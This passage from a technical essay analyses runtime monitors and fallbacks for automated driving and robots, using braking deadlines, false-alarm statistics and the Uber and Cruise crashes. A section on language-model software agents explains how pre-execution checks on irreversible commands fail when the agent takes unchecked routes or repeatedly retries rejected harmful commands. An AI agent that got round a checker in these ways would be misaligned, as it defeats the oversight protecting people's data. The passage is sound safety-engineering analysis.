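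The 2024 method uses the Streetscope Collision Hazard Measure, a trademarked score from 0 to 100. Its inputs include distance, relative speed and acceleration, as well as visibility, traffic and road conditions. For each combination of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and type of harm, the people involved choose the score at which the hazardous event begins. They then inject a fault and measure how long the score takes to pass that threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its FTTI.

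Taking the shortest measured time is consistent with the definition, but further tests can only lower that minimum. If a test campaign leaves out the worst situation, the resulting FTTI will be too long, which is the dangerous direction. A more objective threshold does not correct this error, because the error comes from the choice of situations.

### How long the car has to brake

For the pedestrian example, simple mechanics gives the deadline. A car travels at speed v towards a pedestrian standing in its lane at distance d, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a. Once it brakes fully, it needs v²/2a metres to stop. It can cover the remaining distance at full speed first, so full braking has to begin within:

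t = (d − v²/2a) / v

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 12.1 m to stop. If a pedestrian is 40 m away, the car can travel for 2.0 s (27.9 m) before it must brake.

The monitor in this example raises an alarm after five suspicious images at ten per second, which takes 0.5 s. Computing adds 0.1 s and the build-up of brake pressure 0.3 s, for a total of 0.9 s, which is within the 2.0 s available. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, reports a stricter rule of thumb from the process industry, that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. The 0.9 s response meets this rule too. Dearden regards the 50% as a judgement about how cautious to be.

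At 70 km/h the car needs 23.6 m to stop. That leaves 16.4 m, which the car covers in 0.84 s, so the same monitor is too late.

The table applies the same calculation to other scenes. An emergency stop on a wet road is assumed to reach only 5 m/s².

| Speed | Distance | Braking | Time until full braking must begin | Does 0.9 s fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 40 m | 8 m/s² | 2.0 s | yes |
| 50 km/h | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 1.5 s | yes |
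| 50 km/h | 20 m | 8 m/s² | 0.57 s | no |
| 30 km/h | 20 m | 8 m/s² | 1.9 s | yes |
| 70 km/h | 40 m | 8 m/s² | 0.84 s | no |
| 70 km/h | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 0.11 s | no |

These times run to the start of full braking, not to standstill, which matters when engineers compare them with an FTTI. A car that keeps going at 50 km/h hits the pedestrian after 2.9 s. If it brakes at the last possible moment, it stops after 3.7 s, just in front of the pedestrian. An engineer who took standstill as the end of the reaction and 2.9 s as the limit would wrongly reject this stop as late, because the 2.9 s assumes that the car never slows down. It is simpler to treat the reaction as complete when the brakes reach full force, and to use the latest safe moment for that as the deadline.

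An alarm that misses the deadline can still reduce harm. At 70 km/h the monitor is 0.06 s late, and the car needs 41.1 m to stop but has only 40 m. It hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h, compared with 70 km/h if it had not braked. A pass-or-fail comparison with the FTTI counts both cases as failures. The deadline is the right test for a claim that the car avoids the collision, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a slightly late alarm prevents.

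The designer can close the gap in several ways. With a total of 0.9 s, the car can stop within 40 m from speeds up to about 69 km/h, so limiting the function to 65 km/h would be enough in this scene. Removing one image from the monitor's count saves 0.1 s, which is also enough, but increases false alarms. Faster communication helps too. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that delays grow when many components contribute to a function, and that moving computing to one central computer can reduce them. The central computer then becomes a single point of failure unless the designer adds redundancy.

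Whoever buys the parts also has to divide the 0.9 s among them. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, argues that suppliers can't use a single figure for a whole safety function, because a valve maker needs to know how fast the valve must move. Kenexis's default for chemical plants is 10 s in total, with 1 s for the sensor, 1 s for the logic and 8 s for the valve. Marszal rejects the 50% rule and asks only that the total be shorter than the time available. In the car, the brake supplier would be given 0.3 s and the computer supplier 0.1 s. The remaining 0.5 s comes from the monitor's decision rule, so buying a better component would not shorten it.

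Each part of the total should be a worst case, which can be much longer than the average. According to Analog Devices, safety calculations for industrial networks add up the maximum guaranteed times, and the relevant standard accepts measurements only as a plausibility check on that calculation. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based system that stops a robot when a person comes too close. In one scene, the time from camera exposure to safety decision averaged 35 ms, with a maximum of 58 ms. The paper calls the maximum the worst-case execution time, but it is only the longest time observed while profiling 10,000 cycles across three scenes, and a later cycle could take longer.

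### A clock without an obvious start

The FTTI begins when a fault occurs. A bit flips at a definite moment, even if nobody notices it. But a network that never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs has had that weakness since training, perhaps years before the car first drives towards a wheelchair user. An FTTI counted from training would last until then, and nobody could design a monitor to such a limit.

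Ordinary software has the same difficulty, because ISO's guidelines to ISO 26262 attribute systematic faults to design or specification. The usual solution is to distinguish between dormant and active faults, as Avižienis and colleagues do, and to start the interval when an input activates the fault. The guidelines help less if the network has no fault in this sense but performs too poorly, since they exclude nominal performance from their scope. Engineers who use an FTTI for such a miss are applying the concept outside that scope.

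Even with this convention, a miss has no single starting moment. The interval could start when the pedestrian becomes visible, at the first image without a box, or when the misses have gone on long enough to matter. One missed image is usually harmless, but a run of misses may not be. Suppose the detector itself triggers the brakes, with the same 0.4 s delay for computing and brake pressure as the monitor's alarm. If the car starts 40 m from the pedestrian at 50 km/h, it can still stop in time if the detector finds the pedestrian by the sixteenth image. At 70 km/h, the detector has to do so by the fourth. Missing the pedestrian in the first five images is therefore harmless at 50 km/h but leads to a collision at 70 km/h.

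A monitor could in principle adjust to this. At 50 km/h it could watch for 1.6 s before raising an alarm, which would give the detector time to recover by itself, and at 70 km/h it could decide after four images. But to calculate the time left, it needs the distance to the pedestrian, and the detector has just missed the pedestrian. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, has a radar that measures the time to collision separately. A monitor that relies on the camera alone would have to assume a distance, and if it assumed the worst case, it would raise an alarm on the slightest evidence of a failure.

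Marszal describes a problem in process safety that also applies here, which is that the clock starts before the safety function can respond. When a chemical reactor's cooling pump fails, the process safety time begins at once. But the coolant keeps flowing for a while, the temperature then has to climb through its normal range to the level that triggers the safety function, and the metal sleeve around the thermometer has to warm up too. These delays can take minutes, all of which count towards the process safety time. Marszal, who sits on the committee for IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, reported in January 2025 that the committee planned to base the response-time requirement instead on a *maximum equipment response time*, which runs from when the sensor's reading passes the trigger level until the accident.

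A child who runs towards the road behind a parked van creates the same kind of gap. The danger begins when the child starts to run, but no camera-based monitor can respond until part of the child appears. A monitor that checks for vanishing pedestrians can respond only later, after the detector has found the child once. The interval compared with the monitor's 0.9 s should start at the first image that contains evidence the monitor can use, because an earlier start would include time when the monitor could not respond.

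The FTTI is also defined as a minimum, and across all possible road situations that minimum is zero. Someone can step out 10 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which needs 12.1 m to stop even if it brakes instantly. An FTTI for "missed pedestrian" is therefore useful only for stated conditions, such as a speed of up to 50 km/h and a pedestrian visible from at least 40 m. Engineers can then design a monitor for those conditions. Preventing collisions outside them requires another measure, such as a lower speed near parked cars.

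### Delay against false alarms

The monitor waits for five images because single images are unreliable. At ten images per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of normal images produces 360 false alarms an hour, which would make the car undriveable if each one triggered the brakes.

Waiting for several flagged images in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if false flags were independent, because whatever causes a false flag, such as a reflection or a wet lens, usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. With independent flags, five in a row would begin at any given image with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and the driver would have a false alarm about once in 280,000 hours. Suppose instead that after one false flag the next image is also falsely flagged with probability 80%. The 360 flags then come in about 72 bursts an hour. A burst reaches five images with probability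 0.8⁴, or 41%, so about 29 false alarms an hour remain. To reduce them to one in ten hours, the monitor would have to wait for about 31 flagged images in a row, or 3.1 s.

A camera that takes 30 images per second does not solve the problem. It would capture five images in only 0.17 s, but they would be even more alike, and the same reflection would appear in more of them.

Counting consecutive flags is also a crude rule, since a single unflagged image resets the count. A better rule weights each image by how strongly it indicates a failure and adds up the weights. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) traces such procedures to a 1954 paper by Page. The weight is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the monitor's reading during a failure divided by its probability in normal operation. The sum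 never goes below zero, so a long period of normal driving does not build up a negative total that would hide a later failure. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

For this kind of rule, the theory of change detection gives a simple approximation:

average delay in images ≈ ln(average number of images between false alarms) / information per image

The information per image, measured in *nats*, is the average weight during a failure. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of images in normal operation and 22% during a failure. A flagged image is 22 times as likely during a failure as in normal operation, so its weight is ln 22, or 3.1. An unflagged image is slightly less likely during a failure, and its weight is −0.24. The average during a failure is 0.22 × 3.1 − 0.78 × 0.24, or about 0.5 nats.

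One false alarm in ten hours means one in 360,000 images. The natural logarithm of 360,000 is 12.8, so at 0.5 nats per image the average detection delay is about 26 images, or 2.6 s. With another 0.4 s for computing and brake pressure, the car needs 3.0 s, but it has only 2.0 s at 50 km/h and 0.84 s at 70 km/h.

The logarithm makes it surprisingly hard to buy time by tolerating more false alarms. At one per hour, the delay is still 2.1 s. At one per minute it is 1.3 s, which would fit at 50 km/h, but no driver would accept such a car. Better evidence helps far more:

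| Images flagged during a failure | Information per image | Average delay at one false alarm in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.5 nats | 26 images, 2.6 s |
| 50% | 1.6 nats | 8 images, 0.8 s |
| 80% | 3.2 nats | 4 images, 0.4 s |

At 50 km/h a monitor has 16 images in which to raise the alarm, so it needs at least 0.8 nats per image. At 70 km/h it has four, and only the monitor that flags 80% of images during a failure is fast enough, with almost no margin. The formula gives an average delay, so some alarms would still come late. It is least accurate for delays of only a few images, and it assumes that images are independent, so the delay grows when consecutive images are alike.

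Part of the delay comes from not knowing when the failure begins. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a different design of monitor, which checks a learned function that is supposed to certify that a controller is safe. The certificate is valid only if the function does not rise on average as the system moves. The monitor keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, and at each step multiplies it by a factor that exceeds 1 if the function has risen. If the certificate is valid, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α during a run is at most α, so an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the false alarm rate to at most 1% per run.

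Suppose the pedestrian monitor used the same threshold on six-minute trips. One false alarm in 100 trips is again one in ten hours. If the failure were present from the first image and each image added 0.5 nats, the score would reach 100 after about ln(100)/0.5, or 9 images. But the failure may begin at any of the trip's 3,600 images, and by then the score may have fallen well below 1. The monitor can run a separate test for each possible start and divide the permitted 1% false-alarm probability among them. This raises the threshold from 100 to 360,000 and the delay from about 9 images to 26. The unknown starting time therefore adds ln(3,600)/0.5, or about 16 images, to the delay.

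Cao and colleagues let the designer shift the threshold during a run. A setting that is stricter early on preserves the guarantee on false alarms. The opposite setting favours early detection but generally raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms. In a test on a robot policy, the certificate and its monitors took 0.43 ms per step, so computing time was not the bottleneck. An alarm means that the data no longer support the certificate, not that an accident is imminent. It may come long before the system becomes unsafe, or too late to help.

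### Measured detection times

Hardware faults can be much quicker to detect. Huang and colleagues built their robot safety system from two identical computers that check each other, and injected four kinds of fault into it. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* reports the longest time its detector needed to notice an attack on a video stream. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 70 km/h.

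| What the monitor detects | Detection time | Distance at 70 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processor hangs | 2 ms | 4 cm | Huang and colleagues |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 0.7 m | Huang and colleagues |
| Regular signal from the other computer stops | 52 ms | 1 m | Huang and colleagues |
| Attack on a video stream | up to 247 ms | 4.8 m | *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* |
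| Sensor fault | 2,010 ms | 39 m | Huang and colleagues |

Huang and colleagues set the threshold for a sensor fault at 2,000 ms, and the one for the missing signal at 50 ms, so that brief disturbances would not trigger false alarms. Detection added only about 2 to 10 ms in both cases. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in two seconds, which may be the whole distance to the robot. The design relies on the second computer to keep protecting people during that time. In the car, which has a single camera, the same two-second threshold would use up nearly all of the 40 m.

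A short detection time doesn't ensure a short handling time. In the network attack experiment, the automated analysis took up to 504 ms after detection, and rearranging the car's software took up to 1,710 ms. If detection, analysis and rearrangement each took their longest time, the total would be about 2.5 s, and detection would account for only a tenth of it. In Huang and colleagues' system, a computer that had lost power needed about 40 s to recover. The system's behaviour during that time depends on its fallback, the function or manoeuvre that takes over after an alarm.

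All of the faults in the table produce a sign that a simple check can recognise, such as silence, a low voltage or a gap in the data. The slowest case is *drift*, a gradual or sudden change in the inputs after release. A monitor can quickly detect that the images have changed, but labels are needed to tell whether the detector now misses more people, and they arrive late. Lamaakal and colleagues write that "alarms are not actions" and propose a controller that also chooses the response. It requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate by adding a margin to the sample's error rate. The margin shrinks as more labels arrive. While the limit is too high, the system declines to answer or hands over to something else.

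With few labels, the margin alone can exceed the permitted rate, so the fallback may start even when the model is fine. This is tolerable for the image collections on which Lamaakal and colleagues tested the method. For example, one collection contains images of hospital tissue samples, and a pathologist can examine the slide if the fallback starts.

One can estimate how many more pedestrians a fleet of cars will miss during the delay. Suppose that, for the earlier fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day, a change to winter clothing raises the detector's miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Annotators would have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen encounters for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss at the new rate. If that takes two days, the fleet misses about 1,800 more pedestrians than it would have at the old rate. Confirming the drift can still protect people for the rest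 of the winter, but it takes days, and each missed pedestrian has at most a few seconds before a possible collision.

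## What makes a reaction safe

An alarm that meets the deadline prevents harm only if a safe state exists, the system can reach it from its present situation, and the fallback works without the part that failed. The fallback must also finish in time and must not create a worse hazard than the one it removes.

A car can usually stop, and a stationary car in a city street is fairly safe. An aircraft in flight needs a runway and enough control to land on it before it can stop safely.

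A system may be unable to reach a safe state even if one exists. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that avoids obstacles with a camera and a neural network. If the network fails, the drone can land, and on the ground it no longer needs to detect obstacles. But if it is above a busy road, landing puts it in traffic.

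A fallback can also depend on the failed part. If low sun blinds a car's camera, the car can't use that camera to find a gap at the kerb, whereas braking in a straight line needs little more than working brakes. Pulling over may take eight seconds, which is acceptable after a warning about a dirty lens but too slow when a pedestrian is two seconds away. Full braking with a lorry close behind can cause a serious crash, even if the alarm was false.

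### Holding the last value and slowing down

The simplest reaction is to discard a suspicious output and keep using the last trusted one. If a tracked pedestrian vanishes from the detector's output, the braking function can continue as if the person were still there. This works only briefly, because a walking person moves about half a metre in three images but can cross most of a lane in two seconds. Extrapolating the person's movement extends the useful time a little. Keeping the last trusted output doesn't help if the detector never found the pedestrian, because that output is an empty list.

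Slowing down gives every later reaction more time. With a pedestrian 40 m ahead and brakes that achieve 8 m/s², a car at 50 km/h must start braking fully within 2.0 s, but a car at 30 km/h has 4.3 s. However, slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 2.8 s and about 31 m. It is therefore a good reaction to an early warning, such as fog or a dirty lens, but too slow when the detector is already missing a pedestrian. The car also still relies on the same detector, so if the pedestrian remains undetected, the car hits them at 30 km/h instead of 50.

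### The Uber accident in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h, at night, on a lit road. The accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software did:

| Time before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Response |
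|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, because the object was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None; predicted that it would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | None; same predictions |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for 1 s |
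| 0.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began to slow gently and sounded an alert |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that the object was crossing the road. Keeping those positions would have helped here, because they were useful whatever the object was.

Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second the software could verify the hazard, or the operator could take over, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had not designed the system to brake at full power just to make a collision less severe, so the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

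The car probably could not have stopped even without the one-second delay. With Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s² and 0.3 s to build up brake pressure, it needed to start braking about 1.8 s before impact, which was 0.6 s before the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 1.2 s could still have reduced the impact speed to roughly 43 km/h, ignoring Uber's separate limit on how abruptly the car could brake. The larger loss was the 3.8 s between the first radar detection and the last chance to stop, when the software had data on the pedestrian but took no action.

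Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even if that only makes a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's estimate that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The estimate is weak evidence about other accidents, because engineers knew the details of this one when they revised the software.

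### Handing over to a person

Uber relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The car's first alert came 0.2 s before impact.

Even an attentive driver could not have responded to that alert in time. An investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), cites research finding that most drivers respond within 1.5 s to an easily identifiable hazard directly in front of them. In the earlier example, the monitor needs 0.6 s to raise an alarm about a missed pedestrian, and the brakes need 0.3 s to build up pressure. Adding 1.5 s for the driver brings the total to 2.4 s, but the car has only 2.0 s at 50 km/h.

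UN Regulation 157, which sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, allows much more time. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its own stopping manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. At 50 km/h the car covers 139 m in that time and has to keep driving safely throughout. This suits events that the system can predict, such as reaching the end of a suitable stretch of road, but not a failed pedestrian detector, because the car needs that detector during the ten seconds.

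A handover also requires someone who is paying attention, and long periods of uneventful driving make it hard to stay attentive. Uber originally put two people in each test car. The NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one, and that Uber could have checked recordings of its operators but rarely did. After the crash, the company brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

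### Switching to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally operates the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when a monitor finds that safety is at risk. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces the design to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues.

The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover, and the controller needs reliable inputs. The second requirement is hard to meet when the failed part is a pedestrian detector, because a simpler program for steering and braking won't detect the pedestrians it missed. The LiDAR-triggered emergency brake that Terrosi and colleagues tested avoids this problem by using its own sensor.

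A verified controller can still make some things worse. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studied a neural network that drives a car in a motorway simulator but sometimes receives its data late. When the delay passes 0.1 or 0.2 s, one of two rule-based controllers takes over. The table compares the network alone with the best-balanced switching rule found in the study. Headway is the time gap to the vehicle in front.

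| Average delay | Median headway (network alone → with switching) | Probability of leaving the lane (network alone → with switching) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 3.8 → 4.3 s | 0.6% → 4.1% |
| 0.20 s | 4.0 → 5.9 s | 11.5% → 17.2% |
| 0.30 s | 4.3 → 7.8 s | 28.5% → 35.7% |

Switching kept the car further from the vehicle in front but made it leave its lane more often at every delay, although the rule-based controllers were also meant to prevent lane departures. With long delays, the much larger gap may justify the extra lane departures. At a delay of 0.10 s, the gap grew by less than half a second, while lane departures became more than six times as likely. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is in the next lane, which neither measure includes.

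In principle, Simplex lets engineers retrain the complex controller without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) proves that this is valid if every action must pass a check that cannot be bypassed, the check permits only actions after which the fallback still works, and engineers have certified the fallback in advance. The upper bound on the probability of a safety violation then stays the same, whatever network proposes the actions.

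Terrosi and colleagues found that their monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the driving network had more training. This does not contradict the proof, because their monitor did not meet the proof's conditions. It could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, and nothing stopped the network from driving into situations in which braking no longer helped.

### Stopping, and the Cruise accident in San Francisco

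A car can stop in its lane or pull over first. Stopping in the lane is quick and needs few working parts, but leaves the car in traffic. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it has to steer, find a suitable place and detect what is around it.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, chose between such reactions according to how much of the car still worked:

| State | Condition of the car | Reaction |
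|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Continue until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and return for repair |
| 3 | Malfunction that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over to the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system and steer away from places such as intersections |
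| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The reaction gets simpler as the car loses more of its functions, so the fallback doesn't rely on broken parts. But these levels describe the car's condition, not its surroundings. Cruise had separate rules for collisions, which took into account the type of object and which side of the car was hit.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car began braking about 0.25 s before it hit her at 30 km/h. It ran over her and stopped 1.78 s after the impact. About 0.05 s later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

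According to Exponent's analysis, the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The software located the impact from its most recent tracking data, but just before the collision only the pedestrian's raised leg was visible to the relevant laser sensors. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed there even after a side collision, but an error in its map made the position look unsuitable.

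The brakes and steering worked, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. But the choice of fallback depended on the tracking, which had failed. A fallback is therefore independent of a failure only if the rule that selects it is also independent of that failure. A rule that kept the car stationary after any collision with a possible pedestrian would not have depended on where the impact was.

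In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) criticises the term "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the goal of such manoeuvres. In the standard that defines it, the term means any stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the risk is not minimal. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person is known, including anyone who may be underneath it.

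A short wait before pulling over might have given Cruise's remote staff enough time to intervene. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that the designers may have wanted to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy public criticism. Blocking traffic for a few seconds would have done little harm compared with pulling over.

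A different check, a simple one on wheel rotation, stopped the car after 8.8 s. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the resulting difference in wheel rotation put the system into a degraded state that made the car stop. Without this check, the car could have continued for up to 30 m. The check limited the harm without using any information about a person.

Koopman and Exponent disagree on whether the Cruise car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the other driver's collision. Koopman points to a calculation in Exponent's report that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane, 0.78 s before impact, would have prevented contact. They agree that an attentive human driver would not have driven on afterwards without checking.

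### Planning the fallback before the alarm

In both accidents, the software had to find a suitable reaction during the emergency. Sinha and colleagues instead keep one ready at all times, using *model predictive control*, a method that repeatedly plans the next few seconds, carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again.

Their controller calculates two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the neural network's estimate of the system's position. The fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as speed. Under any wind or other disturbance within stated limits, the fallback plan must end in a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the system can stay safe without the network. Both plans must start with the same action, which the controller takes while the network is reliable. If the network fails immediately afterwards, the system can continue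 with the rest of the fallback plan.

In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. One controller slowed the drone before the road and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side if the drone's vision failed. A second controller looked for a landing place only after the failure, and its drone came down on the road. The first controller was safer, but it slowed the drone even when nothing went wrong. The tests assumed a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but not how well the system detects a failure.

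The team tested the whole system, including an imperfect monitor, on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the test runs also included night, rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The team used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and 900 to test it. With the permitted risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have failed without it. There were almost no runs in which the fallback triggered but the network's error stayed within its limit, even with the permitted risk reduced to 5%.

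The guarantee applies only if the mix of conditions stays the same as in the 100 calibration runs. The calibration data must also include more than 1/δ − 1 failures to limit the chance of missing a failure to δ without raising an alarm every time. Ten failures are enough for a limit of 10%, but a limit of one in 10,000 takes 10,000 failures, which would be very hard to collect for a good pedestrian detector.

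To keep a fallback available, the car would always have to drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road that another sensor, such as radar, has confirmed is clear. It would have to slow down beside parked vans even when the detector reports nobody.

Tsai and Hariri also check actions in advance, but against the requirements of a whole trip. In their simulator, a car has to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They inject faulty commands that may be safe in traffic but make the trip impossible to complete, for example by skipping a checkpoint. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the consequences several steps ahead. If it predicts a problem, it switches to a fallback that keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

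Over 108 runs, the share of successful trips rose from 44% without the monitor to 73% with it. A conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety, also achieved 44% and detected none of the faulty missions. The number of steps the monitor looked ahead made a large difference:

| Steps ahead | Detection rate | Fallbacks per run | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 16.8 | 52% |
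| 2 | 94% | 15.4 | 54% |
| 4 | 86% | 5.2 | 72% |
| 8 | 75% | 5.5 | 73% |

Of the four monitors, the one with the highest detection rate had the fewest successful trips, so choosing by coverage alone would have meant choosing the worst. Tsai and Hariri explain that a monitor with a short look-ahead reacts too late. When a problem is only one step away, slowing down may no longer get the car back to its checkpoint, so the monitor triggers the fallback repeatedly and the trip still fails.

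In the 30 failed runs analysed, the fallback started every time but was not enough, while detection was late or missing in only nine. A better fallback would therefore probably help more than a better monitor. Most of the failures happened in dense traffic, and 24 involved both an incomplete trip and a breach of the driving-safety limits.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by issuing commands itself. If it deletes the only copy of a database, the harm may be complete within milliseconds. A monitor that detects the deletion can prevent the next one but can't restore the data, so a useful check has to run before the command does.

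*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for robots that use such models. If a robot misapplies a surgical tool, no filter can correct the action afterwards. The paper also warns that a slow check can make a correct decision useless when milliseconds matter. This limits how thorough the check can be for a moving robot. A deletion can usually wait, because keeping a file for another ten seconds rarely harms anyone. There may therefore be plenty of time to check the command before it runs, although there is almost none afterwards.

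The check has to cover every route to the harmful result, a requirement Wan and colleagues call the "no bypass" condition. If the check examines only the delete command, the agent may still overwrite the file or write a script that removes it.

Repeated attempts are another weakness. Suppose a checker permits 5% of harmful commands, and an agent tries a different harmful command after each rejection. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful command gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, after ten attempts and 92% after 50. If the checker always gives the same verdict on all of the attempts, the chance stays at 5%. The agent may have no harmful intent, because many agents normally try again after a rejection.

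Wan and colleagues determine the whole set of permitted actions without using the agent's proposals, and limit the probability that this set contains anything harmful. An agent might, for example, be allowed to delete only files that it created during the current task. The number of attempts then doesn't matter, because every attempt is checked against the same set. The risk still adds up over successive decisions. To keep the total risk below 1% over 200 decisions, the average per decision has to be below 0.005%, even if the fallback never fails.

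No checker can make up for missing information. Suppose a folder is either a spare copy or the only one, and the checker has no data that distinguishes the two cases. If it permits deletion 80% of the time when the folder is a spare, it will also permit it 80% of the time when the folder is the only copy. Wan and colleagues prove a general form of this limit:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability of permitting something harmful, β is the probability of refusing something harmless, and δ measures how well the available information separates the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the example, β is 0.2 and δ is 0, so α is at least 0.8. A more sophisticated analysis of the same data can't lower this limit, but searching for a second copy of the folder can, because it increases δ.

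Designers can also make the action reversible. If the delete command moves files to a holding folder for 30 days, and the agent has no permission to empty that folder, a person has that long to notice a mistaken deletion and restore the files.

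## Experiments on whether alarms come in time to help

The *effective coverage* of a monitor is the share of dangerous failures that it detects early enough for a reaction, and in which that reaction ends safely:

effective coverage = P(detected) × P(in time | detected) × P(safe outcome | detected and in time)

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the pedestrian detector's dangerous failures, 80% of those alarms come in time, and 95% of the timely reactions end safely. Effective coverage is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.68, so about 32% of dangerous failures remain, although only 10% go undetected. Late alarms account for 18 of those 32 percentage points. Raising detection to 99% would increase effective coverage only to 75%, while raising the share of timely alarms to 95% would increase it to 81%.

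Engineers have to measure the second and third factors on failures the monitor detects. If they test the brakes by staging alarms two seconds before a collision, they learn whether braking works, but not how many real alarms come that early.

It is also hard to know what would have happened if the system had reacted earlier or differently. Researchers can't rerun a near miss on the road, but they can save the state of a simulation and replay it with a different reaction. Several experiments from 2026 do this with robots and software agents.

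### The last moment at which a stop still works

Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. Only friction holds the object, so it can slide off when the arm changes direction. For each run in which the object fell, the team replayed the movement with an emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on the tray, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. They repeated this until they found the last time step at which a stop still prevented the fall. They collected 5,775 simulated runs and 254 runs with a real arm, where people had to reset the object before every replay.

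The monitor is a neural network that tracks how the object moves relative to the tray. In the real runs, one version reached a precision of 94.4% and a recall of 98.5%. Recall is normally the share of failures that a monitor catches, but Shangguan and colleagues count a late alarm as a false alarm, not a miss. A monitor that caught 80 of 100 failures in time, caught 19 too late and missed one would have a recall of 80/81, or 99%. The high precision in the real runs rules out such a large share of late alarms. Even if every false alarm was a late one, the monitor caught about 93% of the failures in time.

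On average, the alarms came when 93% of the time before the deadline had passed, leaving little time to act. The paper counts this as a strength because stopping early wastes working time. In one real run, the object fell after about 0.86 s, so the remaining 7% would be at most 0.06 s, or about two camera images. A safety engineer would probably want a larger margin.

The robot can also slow down as the predicted risk rises. In the same example, the movement should have taken 1.2 s. With the monitor controlling the speed, the arm finished in 1.3 s without dropping the object. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 s.

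### Timely alarms without a successful repair

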